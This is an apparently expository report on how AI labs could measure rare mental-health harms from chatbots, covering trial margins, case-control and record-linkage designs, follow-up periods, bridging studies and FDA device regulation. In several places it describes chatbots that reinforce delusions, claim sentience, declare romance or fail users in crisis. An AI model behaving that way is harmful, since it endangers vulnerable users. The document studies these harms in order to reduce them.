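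The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once set margins like this for diabetes drugs. Companies could win approval by showing that a drug lowered blood sugar, but the leading cause of death among people with diabetes is cardiovascular disease. In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA therefore asked companies to compare the rates of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in patients who took the new drug and in a control group. The risk ratio is the rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that the upper end was below 1.3.

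The agency also looked at the estimate itself, so a drug that seemed to raise the risk by 50% would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. The agency asked companies to include older and sicker patients, and to have an independent committee classify each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

If a product truly adds no risk and the two groups are the same size, the number of events needed for 80% power is roughly

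*E* = 4 × 7.85 / (ln *M*)²

where *M* is the margin. That comes to 91 events for a margin of 1.8 and 456 for a margin of 1.3. For a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000, a lab would need about 91,000 or 456,000 people in total. For suicide, it would need 650,000 or 3.3 million person-years.

Labs should not simply borrow the FDA's margins. Among a billion people with a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.3 would mean 42,000 extra deaths a year. The agency also weighed a diabetes drug's remaining risk against its proven benefit, and most general-purpose chatbots have no proven benefit for mental health.

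A lab should also apply the margin to a comparison with people who don't use the chatbot. If it compared each update only with its predecessor and allowed a ratio of up to 1.3 every time, five updates could all pass and together make the chatbot 3.7 times as harmful as it was at the start. To claim that an update reduced harm, the lab needs the upper end of the interval for the ratio to be below 1.

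A margin can also become too lenient when harm is rarer than expected. Suppose a lab expects 20 people in 10,000 to be harmed and tolerates ten more, or 1.5 times the expected rate. If only five in 10,000 are harmed in the comparison group, the same margin would allow the rate to triple. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that recalculating margins from the actual event rates changed the outcome of one trial in four. The paper suggests setting both an absolute and a relative margin.

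The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced it, reports that none of the trials prompted by the earlier guidance found an increased risk of events such as heart attacks, and that some drugs reduced the risk. The agency's advisers also wanted requirements after approval to depend on warning signs in each drug's own trials. The draft sets no ratio and instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, with 1,500 people taking it for a year and 500 for two years. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have kidney or cardiovascular disease.

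The FDA relaxed its demands only after many large trials had produced reassuring results. AI labs have no comparable record, so the withdrawal doesn't show that such margins are excessive for chatbots. The newer approach can also miss rare harms. If a harm doesn't occur among 500 people over two years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its two-year risk.

### Starting from the people who were harmed

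In a case-control study, researchers can compare people who have already been harmed (the cases) with similar people who have not (the controls), and check how many in each group had used the chatbot. This requires far fewer people than waiting for a rare harm to occur among users. France has about 11,400 suicides a year, so 300 cases occur there in about ten days. A lab would have to follow more than 2 million ordinary users for a year to observe 300 suicides.

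Suppose 60 of 300 people who died had used a particular chatbot, compared with 40 of 300 controls. The odds ratio, which for a rare harm is close to the risk ratio, is

(60/240) / (40/260) = 1.6

with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 2.5. The main weakness is confounding, since lonely or depressed people may be more likely both to use the chatbot and to die by suicide. Grieving relatives may also search their memories for chatbot use more thoroughly than the controls do. Account records would avoid that problem, but researchers would then need data about people who can no longer consent, and about controls who have little reason to share theirs. To test an update, they could compare cases and controls who all used the chatbot, and check which version each person had.

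A group of cases can mislead without controls. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, suggests that people in a first psychotic episode may be especially vulnerable, because most of the Vanderbilt patients were having one. That follows only if first episodes are less common among similar patients who weren't affected by a chatbot.

A self-controlled study uses each person as their own control. Researchers take people who had a psychiatric emergency and compare how often emergencies occurred soon after some change, such as the start of heavy chatbot use, with how often they occurred at other times. If 400 people had one emergency each during a year, 60 of them in the four weeks after heavy use began and 340 in the other 48 weeks, the rate ratio would be

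(60/4) / (340/48) = 2.1

Anything that stays the same about a person, such as their genes or childhood, cannot explain a difference between two periods of their life. A breakup or the start of a manic episode still could, because it might lead to both heavy use and an emergency. The method also works poorly when the emergency ends a person's chatbot use, either because they die or because they give it up. It intrudes heavily on privacy because researchers need a dated history of each person's chatbot use and medical crises.

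### Hospital and death records

Record linkage matches people in a study to their medical or death records, and it works with randomized groups. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports the results of the suicide prevention trial described earlier. The researchers found from records that 540 of 18,644 patients had harmed themselves, 45 of them fatally. Only 39% of those offered the skills training actively took part, but the researchers could count outcomes for the rest too.

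Even this trial was barely large enough to detect the increase in self-harm with the skills training. The estimated increase was 29%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 64%. For self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, the interval ran from a 6% decrease to a 91% increase, so the researchers could not tell whether the training increased the most serious harm.

Records contain errors, and a doctor may record a suicide attempt as an accident. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, therefore included injuries recorded as possibly self-inflicted, and other injuries if the patient had expressed suicidal thoughts at the same visit. Using several sources also helps. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial* describes a plan in Australia to count suicide attempts by combining ambulance, emergency department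 and hospital data, and to take deaths from coroners' records.

Linking users to their medical records can threaten privacy more than any survey, because it could put someone's medical history next to their intimate conversations. But comparing two model versions doesn't require the conversations. The lab could give an independent body a list of consenting users and the version each one received. That body would obtain the medical outcomes, remove the names and publish the totals, without showing the lab any medical records or the hospital any chats.

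A recent drug investigation shows how much data it can take to rule out a small psychiatric risk. In 2023, the FDA began examining reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The FDA (2024) found no link at first, but it could not rule out a small risk because the trials contained so few cases. Two years later, the FDA (2026) had combined 91 trials covering 107,910 patients. It had also used insurance records to compare self-harm among 2,243,138 people who had started either a GLP-1 drug or a different diabetes drug. It found no increased risk and asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three products. Researchers could not repeat the insurance study for chatbots today, because insurance records show which drugs a person is prescribed but not which chatbot they use.

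### Incident reviews and high-risk volunteers

In a structured incident review, a panel examines every reported death or serious injury. For each one, the panel determines whether the user disclosed the danger, how the chatbot replied, and whether the conversation came before or after the user's decline. The panel can find dangerous behaviour that no test was designed to catch, and one clear case can justify an immediate fix.

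A count of voluntary reports cannot show that harm has become less common. The number of reports rises and falls with news coverage, and many cases never come to light. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody reads the conversations after such a death, it won't be reported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

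Reviewers may also blame the chatbot too readily because they know the outcome. Mixing in conversations from users who came to no harm, and hiding the outcomes from reviewers, would reduce this bias. The review also intrudes on the privacy of people who have died and of the friends and relatives they wrote about, so the panel should ask the family's permission and publish no identifying details.

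A trial large enough to detect an effect is much more feasible when it recruits people at high risk. *A randomized controlled multicenter trial of post-suicide attempt case management*, the plan for a Japanese trial of support after a suicide attempt, assumed that 15% of the control group would have another suicidal event each year. The researchers calculated that they needed 518 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a reduction of about 30%, with several years of follow-up.

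A lab could work with clinics to recruit such patients and randomly assign them to two versions of its chatbot, with clinicians monitoring both groups. This supervision might prevent some of the harm that unsupervised users would suffer, and a safeguard that helps people in treatment might not help someone who has told nobody about their troubles. The lab should avoid searching users' chats for people at high risk without their permission. Many of the people it flagged would not be at high risk, and an unexpected invitation to a suicide study could distress the recipient or reveal their troubles to someone who shares their device.

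### What a lab's scale can and cannot do

A lab with a billion users could argue that only it can run studies of this size. The 5 million people needed to detect a 20% fall in suicides are 0.5% of its users, whereas few universities could recruit even 47,000 people per group. The lab could also argue that finding no harm among so many people is evidence that the harm is rare. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries. Their reports are better evidence that burglary is rare than the same answer from 10% of residents would be, if people answer truthfully.

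But a lab cannot see what happens outside the chat, and a person who has died cannot report it. If the lab learns of only a share *s* of all cases, the rule of three becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*)

Suppose a lab follows a million users for a year and hears of no suicides, but would learn of only 2% of any that occurred. The upper bound on the users' suicide rate is then 15 per 100,000, slightly above the rate in the general population, so the lab would have learned almost nothing.

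When comparing two models, more users can make up for a low *s*, the share of suicides the lab learns of, but only if *s* is the same for both. At 2%, the lab would need about 126 million people per group, instead of the 2.5 million needed if it learned of every suicide. That is still possible with a billion users. If *s* differs between the models, a larger sample only makes the lab more confident in a wrong result. For example, if the new model made people less willing to confide, and the lab learned of 1.6% of suicides instead of 2%, deaths would appear to have fallen by 20% even if the true rate had not changed.

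A lab's large user base is therefore an advantage only when the data on outcomes come from outside the lab. The lab can randomize which version each user gets, and records from health systems and death registries can show who came to harm. Trials in high-risk patients don't need the lab's scale. Four US health systems enrolled 18,882 people in the suicide prevention trial, not far short of the 23,000 needed to detect a 20% cut in self-harm. Such researchers would need the lab to give them access to both versions of the chatbot.

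## How long to follow users when the model keeps changing

A lab that links its users to medical records still has to decide how long to follow them. If it stops after a month, it will miss a harm that takes three months to develop, however many users it follows, but over a year-long study it will probably replace the model before the study ends.

### How long each harm takes to appear

Suppose that half of the people a chatbot will eventually harm come to harm within a time *m*, half of the rest within the next period of the same length, and so on. A study that lasts a time *T* then observes this share of the cases:

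1 − 0.5^(*T*/*m*)

The study has to last about 3.3 times *m* to observe 90% of them. The multiple would be smaller if everyone took about the same time, and larger if a few people took far longer than the rest.

When a chatbot fails to respond properly to a crisis, the follow-up period starts with the conversation in which the user reveals the danger. Of the 36 news articles in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* that gave the time between chatbot use and the outcome, 20 reported less than 48 hours. But 23 of the 29 articles that stated how long the person had used the chatbot described months of use. Someone can evidently talk to a chatbot for months and then come to harm within hours of one conversation.

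If half of these harms occur within two days, a week of follow-up would catch about 90% of them. A month is safer because the two-day figure may be skewed. Journalists can more easily connect a death to a chatbot when it happens the next day, and several articles describe the same case. Even a month may be too short to show that a safeguard reduces suicidal thoughts. The LifeBuoy app did no better than its sham version after 30 days but did clearly better after 60.

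Delusions seem to take days or weeks to develop. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, describe a 26-year-old woman who became deluded after about two sleepless nights of intensive chatting. The man Shah and Morrin describe had a one-week history of worsening behaviour. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old already in treatment for psychosis, who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot while his symptoms barely improved over six weeks. In the slowest of these cases, from Aquilina (2026), *Digital Echo Chambers*, a 13-year-old girl's log of thousands of chat messages began three months before her parents took her to hospital.

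If half of such cases appear within four weeks, a study needs to last about three months. The evidence for the four-week figure is weak. Doctors are most likely to suspect a chatbot when delusions follow days of intense use, so published cases probably overrepresent rapid onsets. Longer chat logs suggest a gradual process. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, an average of more than 20,000 each. Declarations of romantic interest and a chatbot's claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. But such messages might keep people talking, or might appear only once a conversation is already long.

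Dependence and withdrawal from other people seem to take even longer to develop. Attachment was still rising when the four-week Oxford trials ended. Folk and Dunn found that people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated four months later. *Living with AI Companions* measured well-being after about a year.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives better evidence that social effects grow with time. The trial randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with software blocking more than 30 assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, but the two-week group still became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also had more daily contact with people, and this difference grew over the two weeks.

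Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also felt more competent and independent than the one-day group, a difference the researchers had not detected at the end of the break. The two-week group reported still using AI less, which may explain why the benefits lasted. Dropout could have affected these later results too, since 76% of the two-week group answered the last survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

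The break reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, but its effect did not detectably vary with how much time people spent with AI each day. One would expect this if the harm builds up over months or years. However, Zhao and colleagues could not randomize account age, and early adopters may differ from other users.

This design can also save time, because a lab can recruit people who have already used the chatbot for a year and randomly change what half of them receive, instead of following new users for a year. But this measures how quickly people recover, which may not match how quickly they came to harm. It also misses anyone who quit using the chatbot or became too ill to take part before the study began.

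*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a non-randomized study that followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months, gives a more reassuring result. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier, and lonelier people tended to have lower well-being. The researchers did not find this link over the six months and suggest that the effects may be short-lived. The same pattern could appear if lonely people seek more advice from a chatbot without becoming any lonelier.

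In the same study, using ChatGPT for programming was associated with a decline in well-being over time. Loneliness did not explain the decline, but pressure at work might. The results make a large, steady rise in loneliness among ordinary users less likely, but severe dependence in a few people could easily not show up in an average across 3,533 adults.

The table applies the multiple of 3.3 to rough guesses about each harm.

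| Harm | Time in which half of cases appear (assumed) | Minimum follow-up | Basis for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed response to a crisis | 2 days | 1 month after the conversation | Weak: mostly news reports, with a margin added |
| Delusions or mania | 4 weeks | 3 months | Weak: individual cases |
| Emotional dependence | 8 weeks | 6 months | Moderate for its start, weak for its later course |
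| Withdrawal from other people | 16 weeks | 1 year | Weak to moderate: surveys over time and one short trial |

Trials of digital mental health products usually last four to eight weeks. On these assumptions, researchers would observe 75% of cases of delusions or mania, half the cases of dependence and 29% of cases of withdrawal in an eight-week trial. In a four-week trial, they would observe only 16% of cases of withdrawal. A lab that found no harm in such a trial could reasonably say that its chatbot passed a test for early harm, but not that people can safely use it for a year.

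### The precedent from long-term medicines

Drug regulators have also had to decide, with incomplete information, how long to follow patients. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out a standard that regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on for drugs that people take for more than six months to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening.

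| People who take the drug | For how long | What this can show |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any period, including short ones | How often the more common side effects occur |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | Whether common side effects become more or less frequent, and whether delayed ones affect 0.5% to 5% of people |
| 100 | At least 1 year | That a serious side effect probably affects no more than 3% of people within a year, if none occurs |

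The standard focuses on the first months because most side effects first appear then. The 3% comes from the rule of three (3/100), and according to the guideline, the choice of 100 people is largely a matter of judgement. Companies are not expected to measure side effects that affect fewer than 1 person in 1,000.

Labs could copy this structure, following many people briefly and a smaller number for longer, but the guideline's numbers are too low for a widely used chatbot. With a million users, a harm that affected 3% would reach 30,000 people. The guideline calls for more people or longer studies when similar drugs have caused delayed harm, when the evidence of benefit rests on a surrogate endpoint, or when a drug might add to an illness that is already common. All of these concerns apply when millions of distressed people use a chatbot and its maker has tested only its replies.

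### When the model changes before the study ends

Labs can object that the results of a year-long trial would apply to a product that no longer exists. OpenAI replaced the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October one after seven weeks, so even an eight-week trial would have outlasted the August version.

Differences between versions can also matter. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the August version gave fewer desirable replies as a test conversation about self-harm grew longer, while the October version remained more stable. Bergson and colleagues report that doctors documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the period the researchers searched, about 16 would have been documented after that date. Chatbot use was also growing, so the excess doesn't show that GPT-4o caused it, but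 it would be rash to assume that every version carries the same risk.

This objection is strong against a trial that tries to freeze one model for a year. It is weaker against a trial that tests the product as people use it, with all its updates. A person who becomes dependent on ChatGPT over 12 months will have used several versions, and a comparison with people who don't use it would measure the combined effect of those versions.

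A lab could also study a safeguard instead of a model version. Suppose it randomly assigns users to a chatbot with or without break reminders and keeps them in those groups for a year, through three model updates. It can then estimate the effect of the reminders over the whole year and under each model. If the reminders help by a similar amount each time, they will probably help under the next model too. If they help under some models and do harm under others, the average would be misleading. This approach doesn't work when the safeguard is part of the model's training, as much of OpenAI's October 2025 update was, because the lab can't move it unchanged to another model.

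For changes of that kind, a lab could use a rolling holdout, in which a random group of users gets every update three months late. The table shows an invented example, with the number of people per 10,000 harmed each quarter.

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated at once | Model B: 18 | Model C: 17 | Model D: 16 | Model E: 12 | 63 |
| Updated three months late | Model A: 20 | Model B: 18 | Model C: 17 | Model D: 16 | 71 |

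Both groups use models B, C and D, so the harm from those models cancels out when the groups are compared. The difference of eight cases over the year equals the difference between model A (20) and model E (12), even though nobody used either for more than three months. The lab learns how much safer the product has become without keeping anyone on an old model for a year.

The calculation assumes that harm depends only on the model a person is using now. That is plausible for a crisis response but not for dependence, which persists when the model changes. The comparison would still show whether people who get updates earlier fare better.

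### Bridging studies and expiry dates

A bridging study is a short study that checks whether the results of a longer one still apply after a product has changed. For a chatbot, it could begin by comparing the new model's replies with the old one's. *DelusionEval* (2026) made this comparison using transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals with chatbots. Newer models continued 589 different conversation histories from these transcripts, and the researchers compared the results with the replies the users had originally received. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. A lab could run such a test on every update within days. However, each history contains the old model's replies, and with a better model the conversation might never have reached that point.

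The second part would need human participants, whom a lab could randomly assign to the old or new version for four weeks while measuring early signs of trouble. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests asking how certain people are of a belief after a conversation, whether they would consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night. Because these signs only stand in for later harm, the original long study should also measure them and check how well they predict it.

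Small losses can add up over a series of bridging studies, as they can when a lab applies a non-inferiority margin to one update after another. The lab should therefore compare each new version with the one used in the long study rather than with the previous version, and keep the long-study version available to researchers after retiring it. It should also repeat the long study occasionally, because the link between early signs and later harm might also change.

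A lab that can't do this could put an expiry date on its claim. It could write, "In a six-month trial of the model we released in March, our safeguard reduced dependence by a fifth. This claim lapses after a year, or sooner if we change the chatbot's memory or personality without a bridging study." Readers would then know which product the evidence concerns. Even if the claim lapsed soon after the trial, the result would still help the lab decide whether to keep the safeguard.

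### Planning for changes in advance

Makers of medical software already have a way to handle frequent changes. Under a US law from December 2022, the FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device, which lets the maker release the changes in the plan without applying for permission each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan include a description of each change, a protocol for testing and releasing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

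The protocol has to state in advance what result counts as a pass. If a change fails, or the maker departs from the plan in another way, the maker will probably need a new authorization before releasing the change, and the FDA can take legal action if the maker releases it without one. The FDA also advises makers to test on data not used in training, to plan for monitoring after release where appropriate, and to warn users that updates may change how the device performs.

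A US rule for medical devices guards against the gradual decline that a series of bridging studies could miss. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes under that plan. The manufacturer can use a later version only if that version has had its own review.

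General-purpose chatbots don't need such a plan unless they count as medical devices, but a lab could publish one voluntarily. The plan might allow the lab to reword crisis referrals or adjust when the chatbot suggests a break, if each change passes a specified test. It would not suit a whole new model, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and a new model can alter every reply in ways the plan didn't list. A lab could reasonably rely on its existing evidence for small adjustments and require a bridging study or a new trial for a new model.

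### Harm from the change itself

An update can also hurt people because they were attached to the old version. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or withdrew an AI companion or a chatbot that people used as one. In 15 cases, the reasons included safety, regulation or demands from outside parties such as app stores. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, and Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

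For 19 of these changes, the researchers examined about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Programs classified each one for signs of distress. In simplified form, the researchers modelled the daily level of distress as

*a* + *bt* + (*θ* + *ψt* after the change)

where *t* is the number of days since the change, *a* + *bt* is the earlier trend, *θ* is the immediate jump and *ψ* is the shift in the trend afterwards. They also used posts from three unrelated communities to account for outside events.

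After a typical change, the odds of a post expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, anxiety by 10.1% and stress by 5.8%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.11% would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Suicidal expression rose more when a company removed something users relied on for the relationship. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

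Stress declined after the initial jump, at a rate that would have erased the increase in about 15 days. The data end after 14 days, so nobody knows whether the increase disappeared. The study probably overstates the effect of an average update, because Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had drawn documented complaints, and Reddit users may be more attached to their companions than other people are. A classifier may also mistake an angry or dramatic post about losing a chatbot for a sign of illness.

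A lab should start measuring on the day of an update and continue after users' initial reaction has passed. Suppose an update prevents eight serious cases a week, but the change itself causes 20 in each of the first two weeks. After two weeks, there have been 24 more cases than there would have been with the old model. The update breaks even after five weeks, and after 13 it has prevented a net 64 cases. A two-week study would wrongly suggest that the update does more harm than good, while a study that skipped the first two weeks would overstate its benefit.

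The lab could also test ways to make the change easier. It could give everyone the safer model on the same day, so nobody would go without the safeguard, but randomly choose half of them to receive a month's notice and a way to save their old conversations. Letting people keep the old model for a while might also ease the loss, but it would be a bad idea if the lab had replaced that model because it encouraged delusions or suicide.

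## The evidence regulators ask for

A lab can update a general-purpose chatbot in the United States without a regulator approving its safety studies. The lab chooses what to measure, what comparison to make and how long to follow users. To sell the same model there as a treatment for depression, the lab would first have to satisfy the FDA.

### How intended use decides

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The agency can infer that intention from the company's statements and from how it designs and distributes the product. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software devices, such as an app that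 offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day".

Two chatbots could therefore run on the same model, but only the one whose maker says it treats depression would be a device. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the rules because their makers sell them for work, study and conversation, even though many people use them for their mental health. The FDA's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss AI for mental health, and their chair, Ami Bhatt, began by saying that the meeting was not about broadly available AI platforms (transcript, FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025).

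The legal definition of a medical device includes products meant to "mitigate" disease, so a lab's claim to have mitigated psychological harms can raise the question of whether its chatbot is one. A lab that says it has mitigated a harm from its own chatbot is claiming to have fixed a fault, not to relieve anyone's illness. But saying that the chatbot calms people with psychosis or prevents suicides comes much closer to describing a medical device. The more a lab claims for a safeguard, the weaker its argument that the FDA's rules don't apply.

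Labs also have no close precedent to copy. By November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health, and fewer than 20 digital mental health devices of any kind. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### The committee's hypothetical device

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot built on a large language model. Doctors would prescribe it to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the scenario had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software.

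According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted trials to use a stronger comparator than a waiting list and to exclude as few people as possible, so that participants would resemble real patients. It suggested testing the device in stages, starting under clinician supervision. Members also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including how well patients function in daily life and how often the device misses a safety event.

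Measuring missed safety events would take a large trial. Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot misses fewer than 5% of people in danger. By the rule of three, it would need about 60 such people in the trial even if the chatbot missed none. If 2% of participants are in danger at some point and reveal it to the chatbot, the company would have to enrol about 3,000 people.

The committee wanted the company to keep tracking the same kinds of data after release as before, including symptoms, signs of overuse and adverse events, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report problems. Members also wanted the company to watch for changes in the model's performance and for "scope creep", in which a product gradually takes on uses that nobody tested.

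The FDA then asked about versions that would reach more people with less supervision.

| Version of the device | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Sold without a prescription to adults with a diagnosis of depression | Use only for mild depression, a check that the user has the diagnosis, evidence as good as for supervised use, and long-term safety data |
| Diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, and a way to stop or get help when the device is uncertain |
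| Does the same for several conditions | A very high standard of evidence, several layers of assessment, and close monitoring in ordinary use |
| Prescribed to people aged 21 or younger | Large, well-controlled trials involving child specialists, and continuous oversight by clinicians |

Like the riskiest of these versions, a general-purpose chatbot needs no prescription, its users may have any psychiatric condition or none, and some of them are teenagers. Its maker, unlike theirs, doesn't offer it as a way to diagnose or treat anyone. But several of the dangers the committee discussed, such as worsening self-harm and an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, could still arise.

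For the versions without a prescription, the committee agreed that independent investigators should run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time", according to the FDA. Neither the agency's summary nor its minutes specify a number of months, a number of participants or a non-inferiority margin. The advice also doesn't bind the FDA. A lab could follow it in spirit but couldn't claim that its study had met a threshold, because the advice doesn't set one.

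### Trial design on paper and in practice

The FDA's executive summary for the committee gives more detail on trial design. Because of the placebo effect, companies typically run randomized trials with a sham or an active control. Participants should use the control as often and for as long as the device. The FDA lists ways to protect the blinding, such as training staff the same way for both products and having someone independent evaluate the procedures before the main trial.

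The company should choose its endpoints in advance, and they should represent improvements that matter to patients. The study's length depends on how the disorder develops, how long the treatment lasts and what the company wants to say on the label. The FDA also looks for a plan to monitor participants' safety and, if the company wants to sell the product without a prescription, evidence that people can use it correctly without help.

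How much evidence a company must provide depends on the device's risk. The maker of a high-risk device must show directly that it is safe and effective. For a low- or moderate-risk device, the maker can instead use the 510(k) route and show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no similar device exists, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category with its own requirements.

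The FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app from Otsuka and Click Therapeutics, through the 510(k) route in 2024, and its evidence shows what has been enough in practice. Over six weeks, people who already take an antidepressant complete memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In its main trial, Mirai, 386 adults with depression used either Rejoyn or a sham app. Clinicians' ratings of depression improved by about nine points on a 60-point scale with Rejoyn and about seven with the sham. The planned primary analysis, which left out some of the people randomized, narrowly missed statistical significance, while an analysis of everyone randomized reached it.

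The primary analysis is the one a company commits to in advance, so that it can't pick whichever result looks best. The FDA evidently also weighed other evidence, including the consistent direction of the results and the app's low risk. The researchers linked no adverse events to Rejoyn, but only about 190 people used it, so by the rule of three it could still have harmed up to 1.6% of users. Six weeks is also short for detecting dependence. If half of all cases appear within eight weeks, as assumed earlier, only about 40% would appear during a six-week trial.

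A small, short trial is easier to accept for Rejoyn than for a chatbot, because Rejoyn's exercises are fixed and cannot agree with a delusion. CT-155, which Click Therapeutics developed with Boehringer Ingelheim, had a longer trial. The app is for people with schizophrenia who have lost motivation and pleasure. The FDA has designated it a breakthrough device, which speeds up the agency's work on products for serious conditions but does not mean the agency has found that the app works. More than 400 people used either CT-155 or a control app for 16 weeks alongside their medication, and symptoms improved more with CT-155. Under the same assumption about dependence, three quarters of cases would appear during a 16-week trial.

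Some witnesses told the committee that the FDA requires too little evidence. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that 510(k) is the wrong route for AI therapy and that the FDA should require randomized trials. Both criticisms are reasonable for evidence about benefit. For rare harms, a lab should be wary of using FDA clearance as its model, because a trial the size of Rejoyn's could not detect even a large change in suicide attempts.

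### The 2026 discussion paper and the TEMPO pilot

On August 18, 2026, the FDA used a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), to ask the public how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away, and the FDA still hasn't said which uses of generative AI would count as devices.

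The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relies on it. Software that tells a patient to go to an emergency department, for example, acts more independently than software that scores the risk of future heart disease. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chatbot can come to act more independently within a single conversation, starting with general information and ending with instructions. The FDA also recognizes that a tool can do harm by escalating too readily or too rarely. A lab that reported only the crises its chatbot missed would leave out the people it sent to a helpline unnecessarily.

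For testing before release, the FDA is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors earn their credentials. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, had suggested something similar to the committee nine months earlier. A company would first run benchmarks of the device's knowledge, safety and communication. It would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, in one or more of these ways:

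- running the device on real messages that patients sent in the past
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it
- asking clinicians to judge its outputs
- a prospective clinical study

Only the clinical study can show what happens to patients who use the device. The other options test the device's responses to more realistic inputs. The FDA says a clinical study may not always be necessary, so a lab could fairly tell critics that the agency is considering authorizing some medical devices on the kind of evidence labs already collect. However, the FDA would match the evidence to the risk, and an unsupervised chatbot that talks to suicidal people would be near the top for both risk and the evidence required.

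Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger postmarket monitoring, which means collecting safety data once a product is in public use. The case for this trade is that nobody can test every conversation in advance and the model will change anyway. Abrams had opposed leaving such problems until after release, and Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly. The trade also depends on what the monitoring measures, because patients could be getting worse without anyone noticing if a company only repeats its benchmarks every few months.

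The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The comments came from patients, care providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

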